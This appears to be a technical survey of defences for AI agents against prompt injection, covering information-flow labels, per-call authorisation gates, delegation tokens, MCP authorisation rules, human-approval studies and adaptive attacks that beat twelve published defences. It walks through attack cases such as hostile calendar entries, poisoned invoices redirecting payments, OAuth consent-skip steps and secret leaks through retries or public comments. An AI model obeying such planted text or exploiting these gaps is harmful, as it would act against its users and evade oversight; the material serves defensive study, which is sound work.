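Each of these systems guarantees that untrusted text cannot directly supply a decision or an argument that the policy reserves for trusted sources. The guarantee holds if the labels are correct, the policies match what the user wants, the tools work as described and every call passes through the check. The model may be as easy to confuse as before, but the host blocks calls that violate the policy.

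"Directly" is an important qualification. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. Take two data stores, d₁ and d₂, that agree on everything public but may differ in their secrets, written d₁ =ₗ d₂. Let g be the combined effect of the tool calls in one run of the agent. Explicit secrecy requires that

if d₁ =ₗ d₂, then g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)

This means that if the agent makes the same calls on both stores, the public data will be the same afterwards, so no call has copied a secret into a public place. But the definition holds the sequence of calls fixed, and a secret can affect which calls the agent makes. Suppose an agent books a meeting with the lawyers only if a confidential e-mail mentions a merger. Anyone who can see the calendar then learns about the merger, even though the agent copied nothing from the e-mail.

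Denning called this an implicit flow. Her example is the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0". If b was not zero before, its value afterwards reveals whether a was zero, even when the assignment never ran. Noninterference is a stronger property that also rules out implicit flows. It requires that changing the secrets changes nothing an outsider can observe. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive for agents, because it would essentially forbid them from taking public actions after reading any secret data.

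*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies implicit flows that CaMeL misses, although CaMeL tries to track them. In one case, a program sets a variable to indicate that a customer is rich and changes it only if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret and lets the program e-mail its value. A second leak occurs because CaMeL retries programs that fail. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and because the retry loop is outside the tracked part of the system, repeated attempts can extract the whole secret.

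Garby and colleagues respond with a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label. They proved noninterference for every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, and checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The proof is about the software that calls the model, so there is no separate implementation that could fail to match the theory. The theorem does not cover what an outsider can learn from whether a program finishes. A programmer can make exceptions, but only with an explicit "endorse" instruction that a reviewer can find. Endorsing a value as trustworthy does not weaken the protection of secrets.

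No version of the guarantee ensures that a value is true. A hostile e-mail can still make the quarantined model return an empty or misleading summary. A strict policy would stop payment on the invoice with the false account number because the number came from outside. But the number on an honest invoice also comes from outside, so the label shows only that a value needs checking, not whether it is correct.

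FIDES's guarantee also assumes that tool descriptions and the programs behind the tools can be trusted, so it does not cover a connector whose own description contains hostile instructions, like the one Rehberger built to test ChatGPT.

### Finer labels and fewer questions

Much of the work published in 2026 tries to make such systems less inconvenient to use. One approach is to give the planner the policies that the system enforces. FIDES doesn't do this, so its planner may open a variable unnecessarily and lose its trusted status. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called Prudentia, whose planner is given the policies and the current labels. Before opening a variable, the planner must state a reason and list the calls it plans to make next.

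Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which the agent then treats as trusted. If an e-mail contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the e-mail once and let the agent complete them all, instead of approving ten separate calls. Kolluri and colleagues offer no equivalent for secrets, because whether the agent should share private information depends heavily on the situation.

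Another approach is to apply a separate rule to each argument. In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026), every value v has a set of sources O(v) and a trust level τ(v). When the agent combines two values, the sources add up and the lower trust level wins. For each argument i of a tool, the developer sets a minimum trust level mᵢ and a set of forbidden sources Fᵢ, and the call runs only if

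τ(vᵢ) ≥ mᵢ and O(vᵢ) ∩ Fᵢ = ∅

holds for every argument, along with any further checks that the developer has attached. A payment tool could then accept an amount from an invoice but not a payee.

*AGENTCAP* (2026) is more lenient. It rejects a protected argument only if all support for its value comes from untrusted content. An account number from an invoice would pass if it also appeared in the company's list of suppliers. This avoids many pointless refusals, but an attacker could presumably still use an invoice to direct a payment to the wrong supplier on the list.

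*APPA* (2026) keeps a label for the whole run that can only become stricter. For unlabeled data, it lets a classifier assign a label, but only up to a ceiling the developer declared in advance, so a classifier error cannot turn a stranger's text into a fully trusted command. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes one program with loops and branches, and a quarantined model reads screenshots and supplies the answers that determine which branches run.

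Labels describe data but do not record who may act on it. *DelegateGuard* adds that record for agents that pass work to other agents. Each agent receives a capability, in something close to Hardy's sense, that is tied to one holder and one purpose. The agent can narrow the capability when it delegates but never widen it, and the capability stops working if the user cancels the task. The paper also proves that if an agent may write to a place outsiders can observe, no check that ignores the content and quantity of what it writes can prevent a leak there.

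### The calendar request, value by value

The user in LayerX's attack asked Claude to check the latest events and take care of them. Under CaMeL, the privileged model would have to write its program from that sentence alone. It would probably fetch the events, have the quarantined model summarise them and show the user the result. The user didn't mention running anything, so the program is unlikely to include the command tool, and the stranger's entry cannot add it. But CaMeL also could not do much for an honest user. For example, it could resolve a clash between two meetings only if the model had already written a branch for clashes.

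FIDES can respond to what it finds. Suppose the calendar contains three entries and the host can verify who wrote each one. The host trusts only the user's own text. As Costa and colleagues did in their tests, it hides values because they have low integrity, but not because they are private.

| Value | Integrity | Readers | What the planner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁, the user's reminder to build a program | T | {user} | The full text |
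| e₂, a colleague's meeting | U | {user, colleague} | A variable |
| e₃, the stranger's "Task Management" entry | U | {user, stranger} | A variable |
| s, a summary of all three | T ⊔ U ⊔ U = U | {user} | A variable |
| c, a command that the quarantined model extracts from e₃ | U | {user} | A variable |

The stranger wrote e₃ and may read it, but is not allowed to read c. The planner has also read the user's private reminder by the time it questions a quarantined model, and the model's answer inherits the label of that question.

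Suppose the host runs a command only if both the command and the decision to run it are trusted. Suppose also that it sends a message only if the address and the decision to send it are trusted, and the recipient is allowed to read the contents.

| Proposed call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Show s to the user | Allowed | The action is harmless and the user may read s |
| Run the build described in e₁ | Allowed | The decision and the command are both T |
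| Run c | Refused | The command is U |
| Send e₂ back to the colleague, at an address from the user's contacts | Allowed | The colleague is a reader of e₂ |
| Send s to the colleague | Refused | Only the user may read s |
| Open e₃, then run the build described in e₁ | Refused | The decision is now U |

The first two rows show the benefit of labeling individual values. With one trust level for the whole session, the stranger's entry would have blocked the user's own build. With a label on each value, the agent can run the build as long as the planner does not open e₃. A later "thanks" from the user would not release anything, because e₃ is still an untrusted variable.

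The rule for messages is awkwardly strict. If the planner writes "Yes, see you there" to the colleague, the host refuses to send it, because the planner has read e₁ and the permitted readers of everything it writes are now {user}. Kolluri and colleagues use a looser rule, which lets a tool send data if either the decision to send it is trusted or the recipients are permitted to read it. This rule would allow the reply, but it would also allow a private reminder to be sent if the planner misunderstood the request.

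### When the event should decide

Some users want the text of an event to determine what the agent does. FIDES already allows this when the user wrote the event and the host can verify that. If someone else wrote it, the user has to give up some of the protection, and how much depends on the design.

The smallest concession is to use the event only to select from a list of options. A developer might say, "If a colleague has scheduled a build today, run my usual build script." The quarantined model returns yes or no, and the developer's request determines the command. A hostile event could start the build on the wrong day but not change which code runs.

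A choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits, so the outsider's influence is small but not zero, and it accumulates over repeated choices. Ten yes-or-no answers about the same entry can select among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 outcomes, and with enough answers a planner could reconstruct any command the outsider wanted. The host therefore needs to limit both the number of answers and the size of each.

Endorsing the event is a larger concession. The user reads it, declares it trustworthy and lets the planner treat it as the user's own text. This gives the agent the most freedom, but the planner will also treat any instruction the user overlooked as trusted. Approving only the resulting command is a smaller concession, and the host can show the user that the command came from a stranger's calendar entry.

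When a developer asks an agent to fix the errors in Sentry, the agent has to understand reports that anyone could have written and write new code in response, which takes more than choosing from a list. A quarantined model could write the fix, but the fix would be untrusted, and running it would break the rule. Either the developer has to endorse the reports or the code, or the host has to run the code somewhere it can do little harm.

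## The case for guarding the powerful action itself

Labels protect a privileged action only if they are still correct when the data reaches it. Other designs put the protection at the action and assume that an attacker already controls the model. *Delegation Without Trust* requires that any agent be unable to exceed the authority delegated to it, even if an attacker dictates everything the model writes.

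When the guard is on the action itself, it doesn't matter why the model proposed the call. A hostile e-mail and a backdoor planted in the model during training can both lead to the same request to change a bank account, and the same check applies to both. The defender also has less to watch. In the earlier example of six data sources and four privileged actions, guards on the four actions cover all 24 paths, and adding a seventh source requires no new guard.

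### Which tools, and which calls?

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, distinguishes two controls that developers often confuse. Capability gating, a term unrelated to Hardy's capabilities, determines which tools the agent can call. Per-call authorisation checks, outside the model, whether the agent may make a particular call with particular argument values. A support agent may need a refund tool, but that does not mean it may refund any amount to any account. A schema can't make this check, because an attacker's account number has the same format as a customer's.

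In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic, an independent security researcher, published an audit of three toolkits for building agents. The audit examined whether each toolkit, by default, checks the argument values against a policy after the model produces a call, and refuses the call if the check fails.

| Toolkit | What it controls by default | What it does with the argument values |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | Whether a tool with that name exists and, usually, whether the arguments have the right format | Passes them to the tool |
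| LlamaIndex | Whether a tool with that name exists | Passes them to the tool |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit, for payments | Which actions the developer has enabled and what the developer's Stripe key permits | Forwards the amount, customer and other details |

None of the three toolkits checks the values by default. Developers can add a check, such as a pause for human approval, so an agent built with one of these toolkits may still be well protected. Mellafe Zuvic describes the gap as a design choice that leaves the check to developers, not as a vulnerability. The audit covered only public code, so Stripe's servers may apply checks that it missed.

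*Delegation Without Trust* reached a similar conclusion using different methods. Its authors ran a scripted attack in LangGraph, inspected the code of two more toolkits, CrewAI and AutoGen, and analysed MCP's authorisation rules. None of the three toolkits had a built-in limit on what a hijacked agent could do with its tools, and MCP had a partial one. The authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product to impose such limits, but their findings about LangGraph agree with those of the other audit.

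### ScopeGate and the payout account

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, an ordinary program that examines each call before the tool runs. In the main example, an agent manages payments for a merchant, and hostile text leads the model to propose a new account for the merchant's payouts. The call is well formed, but the account belongs to the attacker. ScopeGate applies five rules in order:

1. **Scope.** The tool must appear in the operator's policy. The tool for changing the payout account does, so the call passes.
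2. **Authorisation.** Each restricted argument must match a value on an approved list. The list contains only the merchant's own account, so ScopeGate refuses the call here.
3. **Money ceiling.** In a payment or refund, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a fixed maximum.
4. **Idempotency.** Some actions need a key from a trusted part of the system, which limits the damage from repeated requests.
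5. **Default deny.** The call runs only if it has passed every earlier check, and any error counts as a refusal.

For a call to tool n with argument values vₖ, the rule is

allow only if n ∈ T, vₖ ∈ Aₖ for every restricted argument k, 0 ≤ a ≤ c, and the key is present

where T is the set of tools in the policy, Aₖ is the approved list for argument k, a is the amount and c is the ceiling. The last two conditions apply only to tools that need them.

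Mellafe Zuvic sent the same call through LangChain's normal route and through ScopeGate. LangChain changed the account in a mock payment system, while ScopeGate refused the call at the second rule. The call was fixed in advance to stand in for a hijacked model's output, so the test shows that LangChain's normal route lacks a check that would stop it, but not how often a model would propose such a call. A separate comparison of 27 models addresses that question.

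ScopeGate also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, which used tricks such as invisible characters, lookalike letters and malformed amounts. In an adaptive test, another model had 40 turns to get around ScopeGate and received the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorised attempts, all of which failed. The other turns produced nine malformed calls and two legitimate ones.

Finally, ScopeGate refused none of ten legitimate calls, but this is weak evidence that it is convenient. If the ten were a random sample, a system that wrongly refuses 26% of legitimate calls would have about a one-in-twenty chance of refusing none. A merchant who changes banks would also be refused until the operator updates the list.

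The tests were more useful for finding a mistake in an early version of ScopeGate, which accepted "NaN" ("not a number") as an amount. The program checked whether the amount was above the ceiling, and computers treat that comparison as false for NaN. The present version requires the amount to lie within the permitted range. Even a short program without a language model can have a flaw, but an engineer can find and permanently fix this one.

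### Who writes the policy?

If the model could add an account to ScopeGate's approved list, the e-mail that corrupted the call could also corrupt the list. Mellafe Zuvic therefore bars model output from every part of the policy, including drafts written before the agent is deployed. The policy also must not change during a conversation.

This makes the policy hard to corrupt but also hard to fit to the task. An agent that should e-mail Alice an update needs permission to send messages. The same permission is dangerous when the user only wants a summary of unread mail. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let a language model write a new policy for each request, while an ordinary program enforces it. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain e-mail:

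1. The first policy allows only a search for that e-mail.
2. The list turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The policy-writing model proposes adding the tools for this. Because the change would allow new calls, it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes allowing posts only to that name. This removes permissions, so Progent applies it automatically.
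4. One of the recent messages tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this fools the policy-writing model, adding the tool for sending e-mail would again need approval.

Let C(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a change from P to P′ automatically only if

C(P′) ⊆ C(P)

A solver, a program that settles such logical questions, does the comparison. Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of policy updates on one set of test tasks needed approval.

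Progent violates Mellafe Zuvic's rule, but this is less dangerous than it looks because the model writes the first policy before the agent reads any outside text. An outsider therefore cannot influence that policy, although the model may still make it too broad. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may later cause the update mechanism to relax the rules. The solver detects any such change, and Progent can be set to refuse every expansion, ask a person, or approve them all. The last setting would remove the protection.

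Automatically reducing permissions can also do harm. Suppose the policy after the second step allows posts to anyone on Slack, and a false result at the third step gives an attacker's name as the user's. Restricting posts to that name adds no permission, so Progent would apply the change, and the policy would then allow posts only to the attacker.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) limits an agent's access without handwritten policies or a model in the enforcement step. It builds on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing the password. OAuth divides access into scopes, which are named sets of permissions such as "read e-mail". Some scopes contain others, and *MiniScope* uses this to work out how little access an agent needs.

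There may, however, be no single smallest set of permissions. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope chooses among the remaining options by assigning costs to them, with no discussion of whether the best choice is unique. Suppose an agent has to rename one file, and the service offers one scope for editing everything in a folder and another for renaming any file in the account. Neither scope contains the other. The principle of least privilege rules out asking for both, but someone still has to judge which is less dangerous.

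### One payment within thirty seconds

An agent that needs a permission at nine o'clock may still have it at noon, when it opens a hostile e-mail. *CreepScope* (2026) therefore distinguishes checking each call from limiting how long authority lasts. *AGENTCAP* combines them by issuing a signed token for each approved request. The token names the agent, session, action, resource and purpose, and a separate gateway verifies it just before the tool runs.

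In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The agent must also hold a valid token for checking the balance. A hijacked agent could request another payment token, but it would have to pass all the checks again. One of these checks is on the purpose the model declares, such as paying a bill. A hijacked model can declare a false purpose, so the check described earlier, on where the recipient's details came from, gives more protection.

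AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score t between 0 and 1. With the default settings, the score changes as follows:

- after a normal result, t becomes t + 0.01(1 − t)
- after a refusal or a suspicious result, t becomes 0.7t

An agent's score starts at 0.8, so three refusals in a row reduce it to 0.56, 0.392 and then 0.274. The agent loses permission to change anything after the second refusal and can do nothing after the third. This makes it hard for an attacker to search patiently for a gap in the policy.

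But the score could also let a stranger disrupt legitimate work. The banking example requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. If a hostile e-mail causes one refused call, the agent can no longer pay the user's real bills, and it would need 79 normal results in a row to get back to 0.8. Each attempt to pay before then would lower the score further.

When one agent passes work to another, AgentCap keeps the action and resource the same and limits the rest. If b is the number of calls, e the expiry time and d the number of times an agent may still pass the permission on, the new token must satisfy

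b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d

*DelegateGuard* can narrow the task itself. It defines each permission by its purpose, the kinds of data it covers, the operations it allows and where the data may go. In one example, an agent that summarises a confidential contract can send text to the user and to an internal system. It hands the formatting to a second agent, which may send text only to the user. A hidden instruction in the contract tells the second agent to send certain clauses to an outside web address. DelegateGuard blocks the transfer, and the first agent cannot send them either because it has no permission for that address.

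DelegateGuard's permissions have no expiry time, but they end when the user cancels the task. This matters because an agent may start queued work after the cancellation. In the paper's tests, a plain list of approved destinations let all five of these late actions through, and DelegateGuard stopped them all.

Narrow delegation can greatly reduce what a hijacked agent can do. *Delegation Without Trust* simulated 2,000 cases in a system with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked sub-agent could perform all of them when agents shared one broad credential, but an average of only 1.5 when its permissions were limited to its own task. The simulation assumed that someone had defined each task correctly, which may be the hardest part in practice.

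In tests, DelegateGuard's protection depended heavily on the initial permissions. With the smallest sufficient permissions, none of 45 attacks succeeded. When the researchers added a single outside web address, as a developer might for convenience, 30 of the 45 succeeded. DelegateGuard worked as designed in both cases, but the policy it enforced in the second was bad.

### What a valid token leaves out

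Many services already limit agents through the credentials they issue. Surapani and colleagues compare several kinds of credentials. The table also includes sandboxes, which limit a program instead of an account.

| Protection | What it limits | What a hijacked agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed secret key | Which account or service the agent can use | Anything the key permits, until someone replaces it |
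| OAuth token with a narrow scope | The kind of action, such as sending e-mail | Send any message to anyone |
| Token tied to its holder | Use of a stolen token by someone else | Misuse its own token |
| Sandbox | Files, network connections and other resources | Anything the sandbox permits |

None of these protections records whose words led to the call. According to Surapani and colleagues, an ordinary scope such as "email.send" does not specify the task, the recipient or the permitted content. They recommend recording who delegated authority to whom and where information came from, and checking both records before each call. A service that receives only a token has, at most, the delegation record.

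Nik Kale, an engineer who works on security standards for agents, gives an example in SC Media's *After the identity fix*. A user asks an agent to summarise a PDF that contains hidden instructions. The agent replaces a customer's e-mail address with the attacker's and triggers a password reset. All the credentials and permissions are valid, but the user didn't ask for either change.

MCP's authorisation rules, last revised on 28 July 2026, address the other confused deputy mentioned earlier, an MCP server that uses one fixed identity for many applications. The attack exploits OAuth's consent screen:

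1. The user approves the server once, and the outside service stores a cookie in the user's browser as a record of this consent.
2. The attacker registers an application with the server and sends the user a link.
3. The user clicks the link. The outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
4. The server sends an access code to the attacker's application, which exchanges the code for access to the user's account.

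The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires separate consent for each new application before the server contacts the outside service. It also forbids token passthrough, in which a server forwards an application's token to another service. A server may accept only tokens issued for its own use, and needs a separate token for any service it calls. With passthrough, according to the Model Context Protocol security guide, the second service might trust a token that nobody had properly checked, and its logs might show the wrong caller. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, says the July revision turned lessons from past confused-deputy failures into firm requirements.

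These rules secure how an application gets access. They don't stop an agent that already has proper access from following a stranger's instructions. They also don't cover every connector. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional and advises against using its rules for connectors that exchange messages with the host through a program's standard input and output, as local connectors commonly do. A tool that runs commands, such as Desktop Commander, may therefore have no token to check.

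Even where the rules apply, servers often don't follow them. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a study of 7,973 remote MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered tools without authentication. The protocol's security guide recommends starting with a few low-risk scopes and requesting others when the agent first needs them. But if a server does not specify which scopes a task needs, the application requests every scope the server lists.

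### When the argument is a program

ScopeGate's approved list works well for a payout account because there are only a few correct accounts and someone can list them. A command tool, however, typically takes a single piece of text that can tell the computer to do almost anything.

A list of approved commands would still have stopped LayerX's calendar attack. If the policy had allowed only the user's own build command, the host would not have downloaded and built a stranger's code. Such a list suits someone who runs the same few commands every day, but not a developer who wants an agent to investigate faults.

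The list of approved commands also controls less than it seems to. A command that runs a project's tests executes whatever the test files contain, and a coding agent can usually edit those files. Hostile text could make the agent change a test and then run it with an approved command. To prevent this, the host would have to control the edits too, or limit what the tests can do.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that can read, write and edit files and run commands. Before the agent can access the project's text or any tool output, the host limits the authority that any part of the task may use, so hostile text in a file comes too late to raise the limit. But if the task involves running new code, the limit has to allow that, and the agent may then run the wrong code.

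In that case, the remaining protection is a sandbox. MCP's security guide recommends, but does not require, that hosts run local connectors in one, with minimal access to files and the network until the user grants more. If a host offers one-click installation, it must show the exact command that starts the connector and ask the user to approve it. For a command tool, this approval covers starting the tool, not the commands the agent later sends to it.

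The right limits depend on what the agent needs to do. In the attack through Sentry, a sandbox without a network connection would probably have stopped the agent from downloading the attacker's package, but it would also have blocked packages needed for a real repair. Allowing downloads from a public package registry would solve that problem, but an attacker can publish there too.

A sandbox also protects the computer only while the code stays inside, and coding agents usually write software that will run elsewhere. If hostile text leads the agent to add a flaw to a program, the developer releases the flaw along with the program, even if every command the agent ran inside the sandbox was harmless.

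### Permitted, but wrong

An action can satisfy every rule and still be a mistake. If a false invoice led the agent to pay the wrong supplier, ScopeGate would allow the payment as long as the supplier was on its approved list and the amount did not exceed the ceiling. AgentCap's check on recipients has the same weakness. Its limit on the number of calls prevents the agent from repeating the mistake but not from making it once.

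DelegateGuard encountered this problem in its code review tests. The agents had confidential information about a security flaw and legitimate permission to post review comments, which outsiders could read. In one set of tests, hostile text made the agents leak data in 9 of 45 attacked tasks, each time by posting the confidential information in a comment.

To catch such cases, a host needs evidence that the user wanted the action. The SC Media article proposes a signed "intent digest". When the user makes a request, software outside the model combines a digital fingerprint of the request with the name of an operation and signs the result. A tool then refuses any operation that does not match the digest. A request to summarise a PDF would not match a password reset, so the check would stop the attack in Kale's example.

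It is less clear what the software should sign when a user writes "take care of it". Something has to translate the phrase into an operation, and if a model does this after reading the calendar, the signature will only certify the operation the stranger chose. The proposed digest also leaves out the argument values, so if the user asked for a payment, a payment to the wrong account would match.

*ToolFence* (2026) uses a second language model to judge each call. The judge receives the user's request, the proposed values and the source of each value (the user, a tool or the agent's own reasoning). It can accept an address that the user asked the agent to look up, which ScopeGate would refuse unless an operator had already approved it. This flexibility brings back the original weakness, because the decision depends on a model's judgment.

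Another option is to separate preparing an action from carrying it out. In the version SC Media describes, the agent can draft a change to a customer's e-mail address, but a second tool has to commit it. This tool checks that the draft is recent and may require a person's approval. Without that approval, the separation offers little protection, because a hijacked agent could write the draft and immediately call the second tool.

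*LEANGUARD* (2026) ties the user's confirmation to the exact proposal and to the state of the records at that moment, and each confirmation works only once. If the model later changes the amount, or someone updates the records the decision relied on, the user has to confirm again. If someone writes in a customer's file that the customer has already agreed, the note has no effect, because the host takes its facts from the underlying system and not from the model.

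LEANGUARD also reserves an action before the tool runs. If the connection fails during a one-time payment, the agent cannot repeat the payment while its outcome is unknown. The host can thus ensure that the agent makes exactly the payment the user confirmed, and only once. But the user still has to notice if the account number came from a false invoice.

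## Can approvals and trained models do the work of a boundary?

When a host asks the user to confirm a payment, it relies on the user to notice a wrong account number. Auto mode relies on its classifier to recognise a harmful command. If people or models did this reliably, equal tools would be acceptable, because they would stop harmful chains of calls and let useful ones continue. Several groups have measured how well each performs, although most have a commercial interest.

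### What people approve

In August 2026, when Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code, it also published a study of human reviewers. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Each tester answered permission prompts while working in an environment set up for the study. Partway through the session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text changed, so approving it did no damage.

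The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A second check by a person could have helped only with the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, and the testers refused just six of those. Requiring both to approve a command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

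Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue can explain only part of the problem, because even fresh testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands. The decline may also be partly a selection effect, if the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who had clicked quickly from the start.

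The testers were probably less careful than usual, because they were not working on their own projects and a bad decision would have had no consequences for them. But the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas in LayerX's calendar attack the user would have seen a command to download and build some code, which looks like ordinary work. Auto mode's 89% also comes from the obvious cases.

Anthropic's announcement also doesn't give false-alarm rates. A fair comparison needs to include how often each side refuses harmless commands, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every dangerous one. The announcement reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a refusal by the classifier, but it doesn't give the number of refusals that were mistakes.

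Anthropic's usage data are less artificial. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click through by reflex. The figure is weak evidence by itself, because most commands are safe. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them, which is more telling. A plan describes changes to the user's own project in ordinary language, and people may simply be better at judging that than a line of shell code.

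Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any command and another 43% whose rules are nearly as broad, such as one that allows every Python program. These broad rules still apply outside auto mode.

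Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have had different tasks. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

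Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when agents work longer without stopping. It reports in the same announcement that auto mode users on its business plans produce about 25% more pull requests. Willison, who sells neither a coding agent nor a rival safeguard, agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

These results are also a problem for critics of equal tools, because several of their designs rely on the user when a rule cannot decide. Meta's Rule of Two accepts human approval for an agent with all three risky properties, and both CaMeL and RTBAS can prompt the user before a doubtful call. Prompting rarely should help, but the testers' 17% early in a session suggests that it does not help enough. Those systems could use better prompts, such as whether to run a command that came from a stranger's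 calendar entry. Anthropic's study did not test such prompts.

### Consent to a connector that changes

Installing a connector is also a form of approval, and people rarely revisit it. Anthropic relied on this approval in its reply to LayerX, but the argument depends on the connector staying roughly the same after installation.

PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports that 931 of the 2,517 Claude and ChatGPT connectors the company tracked (37%) changed in some way between mid-May and the end of June 2026.

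| Change to existing connectors | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools | 1,686 |
| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 |
| Tools that accept different inputs | 664 |
| Connectors that began adding their own instructions to the model's context | 283 |
| New permission scopes | 86 |
| Fully read-only connectors that gained tools to create, edit or delete | 21 |
| Tools reclassified from read-only to able to write | 12 |

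Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24. The number that could write rose from 3 to 10, and the number marked as destructive rose from 0 to 4. PromptArmor says such changes rarely come with a notice or a new request for consent.

Most of the changes are probably harmless, since a rewritten description may just be clearer. The 21 read-only connectors that gained write tools are less than 1% of the total. But even a few matter, because every data source the agent already has can reach a new privileged action. In the earlier example with six data sources, a single new write tool adds six possible paths without the user installing anything.

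The 283 connectors with their own instructions raise a different concern. ChatGPT had recently introduced a field that lets a connector add text directly to the model's context. PromptArmor notes that most connectors use it to help the agent use their tools well, but it can also change how the agent behaves elsewhere. The user approved the connector before it had this influence.

A new write tool may still need approval before each use, as it does by default in ChatGPT. That helps only users who keep the default and read the approval prompt. An administrator who has set a whole category of tools to "Always allow" may have approved tools that did not exist yet.

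One-time consent therefore covers a connector's name much better than its powers. A host could ask again after every change, but users would get a stream of prompts about reworded descriptions and would soon approve those by reflex too. Asking only when a connector gains a new kind of power would be far less tiresome. Hosts already have most of the information they need to do this, because they receive the list of tools and their hints.

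PromptArmor sells monitoring for connectors, and a headline about a change every nine minutes helps to sell it. The headline figure gives equal weight to every kind of change, so the figures for write access are a better guide to the danger.

### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

If people are poor reviewers, the case for treating tools equally depends on models resisting attacks. The security expert Bruce Schneier was pessimistic about this in August 2025, writing, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

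Two months later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get past a model's rules). For most of these defences, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually measured with a fixed set of known attacks or with automatic methods not designed for the particular defence.

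Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks instead. An adaptive attacker writes some text, tests it against the defence, scores the result and uses the score to write the next version. They ran this loop with several automatic methods, including reinforcement learning and evolutionary search, and held an online contest with more than 500 people.

Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time:

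- **Instructions to the model.** Spotlighting, the marking technique that Microsoft used in some of its Azure DevOps tools, let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks. The adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.
- **Training on attacks.** Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, succeeded 2% of the time with the fixed set and 96% with the adaptive search.
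- **Separate detectors.** The search beat three of four detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have flagged a lot of honest ones.

On a subset of the tests, the automatic search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants between them succeeded in all.

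The attackers had advantages that a stranger with a calendar invitation lacks. They had large computing budgets, and in the detector tests they saw the detector's confidence score after each attempt. The stranger usually learns nothing from a failed invitation, but anyone can subscribe to a commercial agent, practise on it in private and send only the version that works.

The models in these tests are now old, so the percentages do not apply to current products. All twelve defences tried to make a model recognise or resist hostile text and, unlike CaMeL, none enforced rules about where data may go. The results are therefore evidence only about defences that rely on the model to handle hostile text safely.

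The lead authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies sell models and have no obvious interest in showing that defences fail, which makes the finding more credible. One author works for AI Sequrity Company, a security business that may gain from the finding.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large fixed collection may contain one attack repeated in thousands of slightly different forms, so its size is a poor measure of what a model can withstand.

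### Injection results for newer models

Models have improved considerably since then. In July, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduced Anthropic's figures for the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. That chance was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5%. Schneier still considers preventing prompt injection "impossible in the general case", but he now thinks developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

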